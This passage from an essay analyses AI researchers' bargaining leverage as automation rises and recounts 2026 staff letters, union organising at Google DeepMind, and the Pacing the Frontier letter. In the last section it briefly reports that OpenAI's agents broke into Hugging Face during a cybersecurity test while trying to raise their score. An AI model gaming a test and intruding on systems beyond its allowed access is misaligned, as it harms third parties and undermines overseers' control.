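| Mass threat, almost fully automated | 0.9 | 0.95 | $6 billion | 0.45 months | $1.35 billion | No |
| Small group, no automation | 0.05 | 0 | $2 billion | 0.5 months | $0.5 billion | No |

Two of these inputs have rough real-world comparisons. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's new team rebuilt the company's AI systems from the ground up in about nine months, close to the assumed ten. But Meta kept its computers and much of its other staff, and it could hire experienced people from rivals. A company whose researchers had walked out in protest might find it harder to recruit. The value of a month can be compared with Anthropic's monthly revenue, which its headcount and revenue per employee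 imply was almost $3 billion in 2026. A month's delay in research would not immediately cost a company a month's revenue, but it could eventually cost more if a rival got ahead.

Leverage can rise before it collapses. Between the first case and the second, AI takes over half of the researchers' work, yet their threat becomes stronger because each month of progress is worth three times as much. This could happen if AI made the remaining researchers more productive, or if companies thought they were close to a decisive lead. Staff would then be earning more than ever and would see little sign of trouble. If a month of progress is worth $6 billion, a threat by 90% of staff stops working once AI can do about 89% of their work.

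Staff leverage falls steeply near full automation because it depends on the share of the work that AI can't do. Going from no automation to 5% reduces that leverage by a twentieth, but going from 90% to 95% halves what is left. In the third case, even a walkout by every researcher would be worth only $1.5 billion.

The share of staff involved in the fourth case is about the same as the 5% of Alphabet's employees who signed the Maven letter. A threat worth $0.5 billion can still be enough to win a cheap concession, as Maven was, but not one that costs $3 billion. To win the larger concession with no automation and a month worth $2 billion, at least 30% of the researchers would have to be ready to leave.

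### Where the model could mislead

The model keeps the cost of the concession fixed, which is reasonable for a military contract of a known size but less so for an inclusive value process. The more powerful AI becomes, the more its controllers give up by letting others decide what it is for. If the cost of the concession rose from $3 billion to $9 billion while the value of a month also tripled, the threat would go from being worth three times the concession to one and a half times, so leverage would fall from the beginning. Staff who want to give the public a say may therefore have less time than staff who want to stop a contract.

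A month's progress could also become far more valuable than $6 billion. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years or so. For a company about to make such progress, losing even two weeks might be disastrous. With 95% of the work automated, the threat in the third case would succeed again if a month were worth more than about $13.3 billion. So researchers might briefly have great leverage just before they lose it, but waiting for that moment would be risky.

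Some researchers also matter more than others. If the 5% in the fourth case did half of the work that moves the company forward, their departure would set it back five months, and their threat would be worth $5 billion. Altman has joked that some researchers are 10,000 times as productive as ordinary ones, and if anything like that is true, a few dozen people could matter more than a thousand colleagues. But so small a group is easy to buy off. Paying 20 of them $100 million each would cost $2 billion, which is less than the concession would cost. Google kept DeepMind's founders in much the same way in 2017. A large group is harder to bribe, and losing a whole group does extra damage because research depends on teams that have worked together for years and on knowledge that nobody has written down.

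The formula also assumes that research tasks are independent, so that automating 95% of them removes 95% of the delay. But the tasks may depend on each other. If AI could write all the code and run all the experiments but still needed people to choose which experiments were worth running, losing those people could stop the research. The delay in the third case would then be the full nine months, and the threat would be worth $27 billion. Leverage would keep rising almost until AI could do the last human task, and then fall to zero.

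Limited computing power makes this more plausible. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, giving 900 times as much thinking. The researchers still expected the computing power available for experiments to hold back progress. If chips are the scarce resource, good judgement about how to use them is valuable, and the people who have it could keep some leverage for a long time. But scarce chips also mean that a company loses less when people leave whose ideas it had no room to test. And the last people whose judgement is needed may well be senior research managers or executives, who are close to being controllers themselves. Other people would still have to run the data centres and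 make the chips, but most of them do not work for AI companies and would need to organise separately.

The speed of automation also affects whether staff can use their leverage in time. If automation comes gradually, staff can watch their leverage change and act before it is gone. Controllers can watch it too, and may drag out talks until they no longer need an agreement. Any promise they made during those talks would also be subject to the commitment problem. If automation comes suddenly, with one new model raising the replaceable share from 0.5 to 0.95, staff may not notice that their leverage has peaked.

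Controllers may know the replaceable share better than staff do, and could mislead staff in either direction. Staff who think the share is 0.5 when it is really 0.95 would overestimate their leverage tenfold, and might walk out and lose everything. If they believe an exaggerated claim of 0.95, they might not even threaten to leave. For now, researchers can judge for themselves because they use the tools every day, though measuring automation across a whole company is hard even for the people running it. Bluffing would become much easier once access to the best models narrows.

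When nobody knows how much time is left, it is safer to act early. In the first case, staff already have three times the leverage they need. They gain nothing by waiting for the second case if their demand stays the same, and they could lose all their leverage if they wait too long.

### Acting together

Acting early is difficult because nobody wants to go first. A researcher who is the only one threatening to leave risks a job and unvested shares for almost no effect, and may reasonably wait to see whether others join. A conditional pledge tries to solve this by binding people only once enough others have signed.

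*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes one in detail. Researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if a minimum number of employees at each leading company made the same promise. The suggested list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Those who took part could go on holiday, take unpaid leave, or come to the office and work only on safety. A website would keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, and until then would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

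People who signed the pledge would not be alone, but they could still lose their jobs. That would be worse for people on work visas, who may have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, though many have since become citizens or permanent residents. Chinese researchers could face worse than dismissal. The website would also have to confirm, without alerting the employer, that each person worked at a frontier company. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

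Choosing the threshold is also hard. If it is too low, the walkout begins with too few people to matter; in the model's first case, anything below 30% would fail. If it is too high, the pledge may never take effect, and controllers would see from the published numbers how weak the opposition was. No one could force people to keep their word, and some would surely reconsider when their names were about to become public.

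A pledge across the whole industry also reduces what each company loses from a walkout, because its rivals stop too and much of the value of a month's progress comes from staying ahead of them. Suppose this cut the value of a month from $2 billion to $0.5 billion. A walkout by 90% of researchers would then be worth only $2.25 billion, and controllers would refuse the $3 billion concession unless they thought the chance of a walkout was above two in three. This matters little for the pledge's intended purpose of slowing AI down, since the pause itself achieves that. Staff who wanted to win a say for the public might do better to threaten one company at a time, while its competitors kept working.

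## February to April 2026: letters against military terms

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed the frontier AI companies one by one to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. A company that refused alone risked losing the work to a rival. Staff at Google and OpenAI urged the companies in an open letter to refuse together, but within about two months both employers had signed agreements with the Pentagon.

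### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

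Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

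The Pentagon replied that companies should not dictate how the military uses their products when fighting or preparing for war, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. A senior defence official also said the department had offered Anthropic concessions.

Officials had threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut its products out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the label implied Claude, Anthropic's model, was a danger, while using the Act implied it was essential. On 27 February the Pentagon chose the label, which no American company had received before. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, called the decision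 "attempted corporate murder". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon a few hours after the decision.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was circulating before Anthropic's deadline ran out. Its signatories, all current employees of Google or OpenAI, urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

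The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. That probably made it easier to collect names from two rivals, whose staff could hardly organise on each other's internal systems. The organisers confirmed that every signatory worked at one of the companies, so executives could not dismiss the list as padded. They also let people hide their names from the public, and about half of the early signatories did. Anonymity made signing safer, but it also made a signature weaker evidence that someone would take a risk.

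The signatories accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that its rival would agree first. They argued that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. This is a coordination problem. Suppose Google and OpenAI would both prefer to refuse, but neither wants to be the only one that loses the work and faces punishment. Both may then sign terms they dislike because each expects the other to sign. If each knew the other would refuse, both could refuse.

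The letter could supply only part of that information. It showed OpenAI's researchers that hundreds of people at Google shared their objections, which may have made them feel less alone, but it could not show Altman what Google's managers would do. Information also doesn't help if a company would rather take a contract its rival has turned down, because learning that the rival will refuse makes signing more attractive. Only a binding agreement between the companies would help then. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like this second case, since it knew that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

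The number of signatories grew quickly. Axios counted more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. Engadget reported over 450 the next day, almost 400 of them from Google. By 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The Next Web later reported about 800 from Google and about 100 from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gave a total of nearly 1,000.

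Those 800 people were about 0.4% of Alphabet's workforce, compared with roughly 5% for the Maven letter in 2018. OpenAI's 100 signers were about 2% of its staff, whereas 97% had signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Support was probably higher than 0.4% among the people who build Google's models, because most Alphabet employees do not work on AI.

### Other letters, a court brief and a resignation

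More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on the use of its Gemini models, as The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

On 27 February a coalition of unions and worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft also urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands and to be more open about contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Anthropic drew sympathy from people who were not critics of military AI, including Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven. He said no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

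Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the supply-chain label in early March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Dean, filed a court brief supporting the company. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would make the country less competitive. A brief needs only a few well-informed people and can be useful even if their employers concede nothing. It is hard to tell whether this one influenced the judges.

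Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026)). OpenAI responded that she had not led all of its robotics work and was not a researcher (The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026)). Her departure drew attention to the deal but was unlikely to slow work on the language models the Pentagon wanted.

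### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

On the day of the deal, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But the contract, which OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes in part, lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

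OpenAI said it had other protections. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones; it would keep control of its safety systems; and employees with security clearances would monitor the work. It also said the contract tied the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if the government later relaxed them.

The deal led to dissent among staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Nolan reported that Altman apologised for an agreement that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI announced that it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban explicitly covers the use of personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had warned about. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

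That was the staff's clearest gain of the spring, though the boycott may have done as much as the staff to secure it. It was also a fairly easy concession, because OpenAI said the department already shared its commitment on domestic surveillance. The new wording does not change the weapons clause, and the word "intentional" leaves officials some room to argue that any surveillance was accidental. Kalinowski resigned five days after the change, so her resignation cannot have caused it.

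Google's staff had more time to organise. In April The Information reported that Google was in talks with the Pentagon about "all lawful uses" of its AI on classified networks. On 27 April organisers sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter with more than 580 signatures. More than 20 of the signatories were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, and about a third asked to stay anonymous, The Next Web reported. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) put the total at more than 600.

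These signatories went further than those in February and asked Google to refuse all classified work. The military's classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google could not see what its models were doing there or enforce any limits it negotiated. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes their statement that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses.

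Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that same Monday, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The agreement also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a research fellow at LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract offered a firmer guarantee on surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

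Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful". The letter gathered about 1,000 signatures, but Google did not back down. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating. Secrecy may explain some of the difference between Google and OpenAI. OpenAI had announced its deal and published some of the terms, which gave staff and customers something specific to criticize.

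### Anthropic's dispute at the end of 2026

Courts have reached opposite results on two versions of the supply-chain label, which the government issued under different laws. On 28 August a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

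Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

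The September ruling could also affect companies that let an inclusive process decide their models' values. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If a citizens' panel decided that a company's model should never help a government identify its critics, and the company trained the model to refuse, officials could call that refusal a supply-chain risk too. This could make the panel's decision expensive for the company to follow, though it would not overturn it. Staff who persuaded their employer to hand such decisions to a panel might therefore still face pressure from the government.

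### What part staff opinion played

Anthropic's leaders seem to have refused without any public campaign by their own staff. Amodei's statement does not mention employees' views, and "We Will Not Be Divided" was for people at Google and OpenAI. Staff may still have had some influence. Anthropic had hired researchers such as Jan Leike, who left OpenAI complaining that it neglected safety, and Amodei could guess how they would react if he gave in. Such influence leaves no record and is hard to separate from Amodei's own convictions or Anthropic's interest in its reputation for caution.

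Anthropic kept both limits and lost its defence business. OpenAI's leaders said they shared the staff's red lines, and they improved the surveillance terms after a public backlash. Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier and conceded nothing. Letters may therefore work best when executives already want much of what the signatories ask for. But three companies are too few to be sure, and Google also had Anthropic's punishment to consider.

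None of the letters came with a threat to leave. Controllers therefore had little reason to expect a walkout, so in the earlier bargaining model the value of the threat was close to zero. Conceding to employees had also become more expensive. When Google gave up Maven, it lost a contract worth a few million dollars and the government did not blacklist it. In 2026 a company that refused the military's terms could be excluded from defence work, when the Pentagon was requesting $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone. Without a threat, the signatories could only embarrass executives or help those who already wanted to refuse.

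A promise to resign and join Anthropic would have been harder to ignore than the letters. Anthropic was hiring quickly and had just rejected the terms that the signatories opposed, so the signatories had a better alternative to their jobs than most people who resign in protest. Each departure would also have strengthened a direct competitor. There was little time to organise such a promise before OpenAI signed, but Google's staff had two months. By May, the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to make Google more open about its military work.

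## April to December 2026: the union drive at Google DeepMind

Google could ignore its employees' April letter about the Pentagon contract because nothing obliged it to answer them. Some staff at Google DeepMind's London office want a trade union that the company would have to bargain with. No frontier AI company recognises a union yet, and in early December 2026 the organisers were expecting a ballot on whether DeepMind should be the first to do so.

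### From the first vote to the application

The drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Around the time Google signed the Pentagon contract, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) dates this vote to April, but the union's statement dates it to May.

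*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that only union members voted, although some headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Press reports have not said how many members there were. The 98% therefore shows agreement among the members but does not show that most of the office agreed with them.

In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly and gave it ten working days to reply. On 19 May Google refused but offered talks through Acas, the public mediation service. The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had passed the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. On 12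 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides such disputes.

Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. In May the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reported "over 1,000" workers at the London offices. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported 1,200. The larger figure may count the whole London office and the smaller one the group named in the application, or "over 1,000" may be a loose way of saying 1,200.

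### How a British union wins recognition

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can use a statutory procedure:

1. The union asks for recognition in writing, and the employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer to negotiate.
2. If they reach no agreement, the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee. At least 10% of the workers it wants to represent must be members, though ministers can now lower that figure to as little as 2%. The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished a second test, under which the union had to show that a majority would probably support recognition.
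3. The employer and the union agree which workers the union would bargain for, known as the bargaining unit. If they cannot agree, the committee decides.
4. If most of the unit already belong to the union, the committee can order recognition without a vote. Otherwise the workers hold a ballot, and the union wins if more vote yes than no. Before the 2025 Act, the yes votes also had to come from at least 40% of the unit.
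5. If the union wins, the two sides agree how they will bargain. If they fail, the committee imposes a procedure that a court can enforce.

At DeepMind the unions would need about 100 to 120 members to get past the second step. The end of the 40% rule matters more. The organisers hope over half of the 1,200 will vote. If 600 voted, 301 yes votes would now be enough, whereas the old rule would have required 480.

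The third step could cause trouble. In a parallel case, the CWU's technology branch and the firm that employs the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff could not agree on how to treat managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for late October. *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (Wiki Workers United, 2026) sets out the union's side. Many senior researchers at an AI company manage other people, so a similar dispute at DeepMind could decide whether the union bargains for the staff Google would find hardest to replace.

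If the unions lost the ballot, they could not apply again for the same group for three years. By then it would be about 2030, well after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, so DeepMind's staff may get only one attempt while they still have much leverage. The organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers.

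Google has been more welcoming to another union, Prospect. On 30 October unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers who keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Three days later Google announced that it would let Prospect recruit among its more than 7,000 UK staff. Prospect wants to bargain over pay, flexible working and how Google rolls out AI. Google may find these demands easier to accept than demands about its military customers.

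### What the union could bargain over

The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, and to restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also want an independent ethics oversight body. DeepMind's earlier ethics board met once, a decade before these demands. Finally, they want each employee to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

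None of these demands is about pay. A union that wins recognition through the committee can insist on bargaining over only pay, hours and holidays. Google used almost the same words in May, when it told AFP that it had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). According to Steinhorn, Google was arguing by December that staff could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they worked on.

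Google is right about the legal minimum. The two sides may bargain over more, but the union cannot make Google do so, so it would need another way to put pressure on the company. The organisers seem to accept this. In an email on the day of the application they told colleagues, "we want a say in how AI is developed and deployed", but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been "very direct". The researcher said it worked by making controversial projects too costly to continue. The researcher also hoped that a union could win staff a place in Google's ethics reviews, in decisions about deployment or even on Alphabet's board.

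The right to refuse work probably has the best legal prospects, because it concerns what employees have to do. A British union can lawfully call a strike only over a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to keep the FA Cup final off South African television in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. In a House of Lords case five years later, Lord Cross rejected the idea that a union could convert an unrelated dispute simply by demanding such a term. DeepMind's staff could answer that the term is what they want. They would find it much harder to present cancelling the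 Pentagon contract as a term of their employment.

A right of refusal would have protected the nine Google engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018, but they had influence because they were hard to replace. If a willing colleague or an AI agent can take over the task, a refusal keeps one person's conscience clear but does not stop the project. The right would therefore matter less to Google as its employees become easier to replace.

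### What a research strike would cost Google

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that DeepMind staff around the world were also considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back improvements to core products such as Gemini. British staff who kept such a strike secret, as in Lovely's account, would lose their legal protection, because protected industrial action requires a ballot of union members and advance notice to the employer. An open research strike over a military contract might also be unprotected if a court found that the dispute was not mainly about employment. Employers can also withhold pay from people who do only part of their job.

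A strike has one advantage over resignation, which is that strikers keep their jobs and can go back to work once Google concedes. DeepMind's non-compete terms can stop researchers who leave from joining a rival for up to a year.

The cost to Google would depend on how many people took part. If a tenth of its AI research stopped for three months and AI could do half of the missing work, Google would fall about four and a half days behind. That delay would cost it $0.9 billion if a month of progress is worth $6 billion, the higher of the two values in the earlier bargaining model. Google might well give up a small contract to avoid that loss. But a company worth trillions of dollars can afford to lose $0.9 billion, and dropping the Pentagon could get Google excluded from defence work, as Anthropic was.

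Delay hurts a company more when it is already behind, as Google seemed to be in August. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described DeepMind's troubles that month, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis was becoming DeepMind's chairman, and Jeff Dean was leaving to start a company. Dean had supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, so staff who objected to military work were losing a senior ally.

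Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance. This supports a full strike rather than a research strike, which would let maintenance continue and which customers might not notice for months.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong gag clause

The clearest concession of the year at DeepMind followed Liguori's resignation. She had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently and had taken part in the union drive. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer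 Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She formally resigned on 20 October.

Liguori then disclosed that her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. OpenAI had presented its non-disparagement clause to departing employees, but DeepMind put one in the employment contract, so staff accepted it before they knew what they might want to criticise. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier AI company with such a restrictive clause.

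Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reported that her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar terms. Dozens joined a group to discuss them. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people". British law already prevents contracts from blocking disclosures covered by whistleblower protection, but those might not include moral objections to military work. Liguori told Breese that she had taken the risk of a lawsuit seriously.

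Google backed down within about two weeks. In early November an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. New recruits would no longer face restrictions after they left, but existing contracts did not change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By 1 December Google was looking to amend those too, Steinhorn reported. An amended contract would protect staff better than an executive's assurance, but neither would necessarily free them to criticise Google while they still worked there.

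Liguori's departure did not slow work on Gemini. She had leverage because she was willing to disclose the clause, and Google would only have drawn more attention to it by suing her. As at OpenAI in 2024, the company also had little to lose by giving way, since it kept all its military contracts. The organisers say that managers have since been more timid in opposing the union, though organisers have an obvious reason to say so before a ballot.

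### A union compared with a letter

Google would have to meet a recognised union and give it the information it needed for bargaining, and could not normally try to end the arrangement for three years. The people who signed the Maven letter had no recognised union to object on their behalf when Google dropped its weapons pledge. If Google planned to make 20 or more of the staff the union represented redundant within 90 days, it would also have to consult the union first. The union might then learn early that Google expected AI to take over those employees' work, though it could not veto the cuts.

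Recognition would add less to the staff's power to strike, because an unrecognised union can also ballot its members and call a lawful strike. It would help mainly if it persuaded more people to join the union. Even a well-supported strike in London would leave DeepMind's other offices working. DeepMind has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, and the British recognition procedure does not cover those abroad. The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them, but according to WIRED they mean those companies' UK employees.

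A recognised union would still represent only the people in its bargaining unit. They could accept a large pay rise from Google in exchange for dropping their ethical demands, and Gemini's users and the people living under military surveillance would have no vote. The published demands do not specify who would appoint the members of the ethics body. Liguori argues that regulation of AI cannot succeed unless workers are free to speak, because they are the first to see the technology change. A union could protect some of the workers who speak, and the public would then know more about Google's decisions but still have no power to make them.

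## July to October 2026: the Pacing the Frontier letter and the dismissals at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents had been trying to raise their test score, and that Sam Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

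A week later more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Sofia Liguori, who would soon resign from DeepMind in protest, was one of them. The signatories wanted the US government to act and demanded nothing from their employers, some of which also wanted this.

### A request to Washington

The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that the world might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company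 or country from slowing down alone.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. For example, governments might agree that nobody may train a system above some level until certain safety tests exist, and send inspectors to check how companies use their chips.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they did not promise to slow their own work. They also did not specify what the tools should be or who should decide when to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

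The letter's request was modest enough to attract signers who disagreed about a lot. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

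Most earlier staff letters asked managers to adopt a policy or to share decisions with employees. Pacing the Frontier would give some power to governments, so it came closer to seeking a say for people outside the companies. However, officials would hold that power, and the letter concerned only how fast AI improves, not whose values it serves. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, agreed with the company's stated view that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress. He added that this would be impossible unless the public knew more about what companies were training and using internally.

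Pacing could also prolong staff leverage, because companies would need their researchers for longer if governments delayed the automation of AI research. Staff and the public would then have more time to win an inclusive value process. None of the signatories' published arguments depends on this effect, but it gives researchers a private as well as a public interest in the letter's request.

### How many signed

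The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. On the first evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it. Mowshowitz published the results:

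| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

The LinkedIn figures are rough. OpenAI's is more than twice the 4,500 employees it reportedly had in March, perhaps because contractors and former staff also list the company on their profiles. If OpenAI had between 4,500 employees and the 8,000 it planned to have by December, 4% to 8% of them had signed. Anthropic's figure is close to the company's own count. Google's 199 signatories were about 0.1% of Alphabet's employees.

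All of these percentages are far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who signed the letter for Altman's return in November 2023. Some employees who did not sign may still have agreed, because these counts cover only the first day and most employees had nothing personal at stake. In 2023 the staff's jobs, shares and chief executive all depended on the outcome. But the low turnout limits what the letter could have achieved as a threat. In the earlier bargaining model, losing 9.8% of its researchers would set Anthropic back by only about a month, even if AI could do none of their work.

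Senior researchers were better represented than these percentages suggest. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines near the top, and recruiters and sales staff further down. About 24% of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, a smaller share than in the February and April letters on military AI. The signatories of those letters were opposing terms that their employers might accept, whereas Anthropic employees who signed in July were signing alongside their chief executive.

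### Staff leverage or joint lobbying

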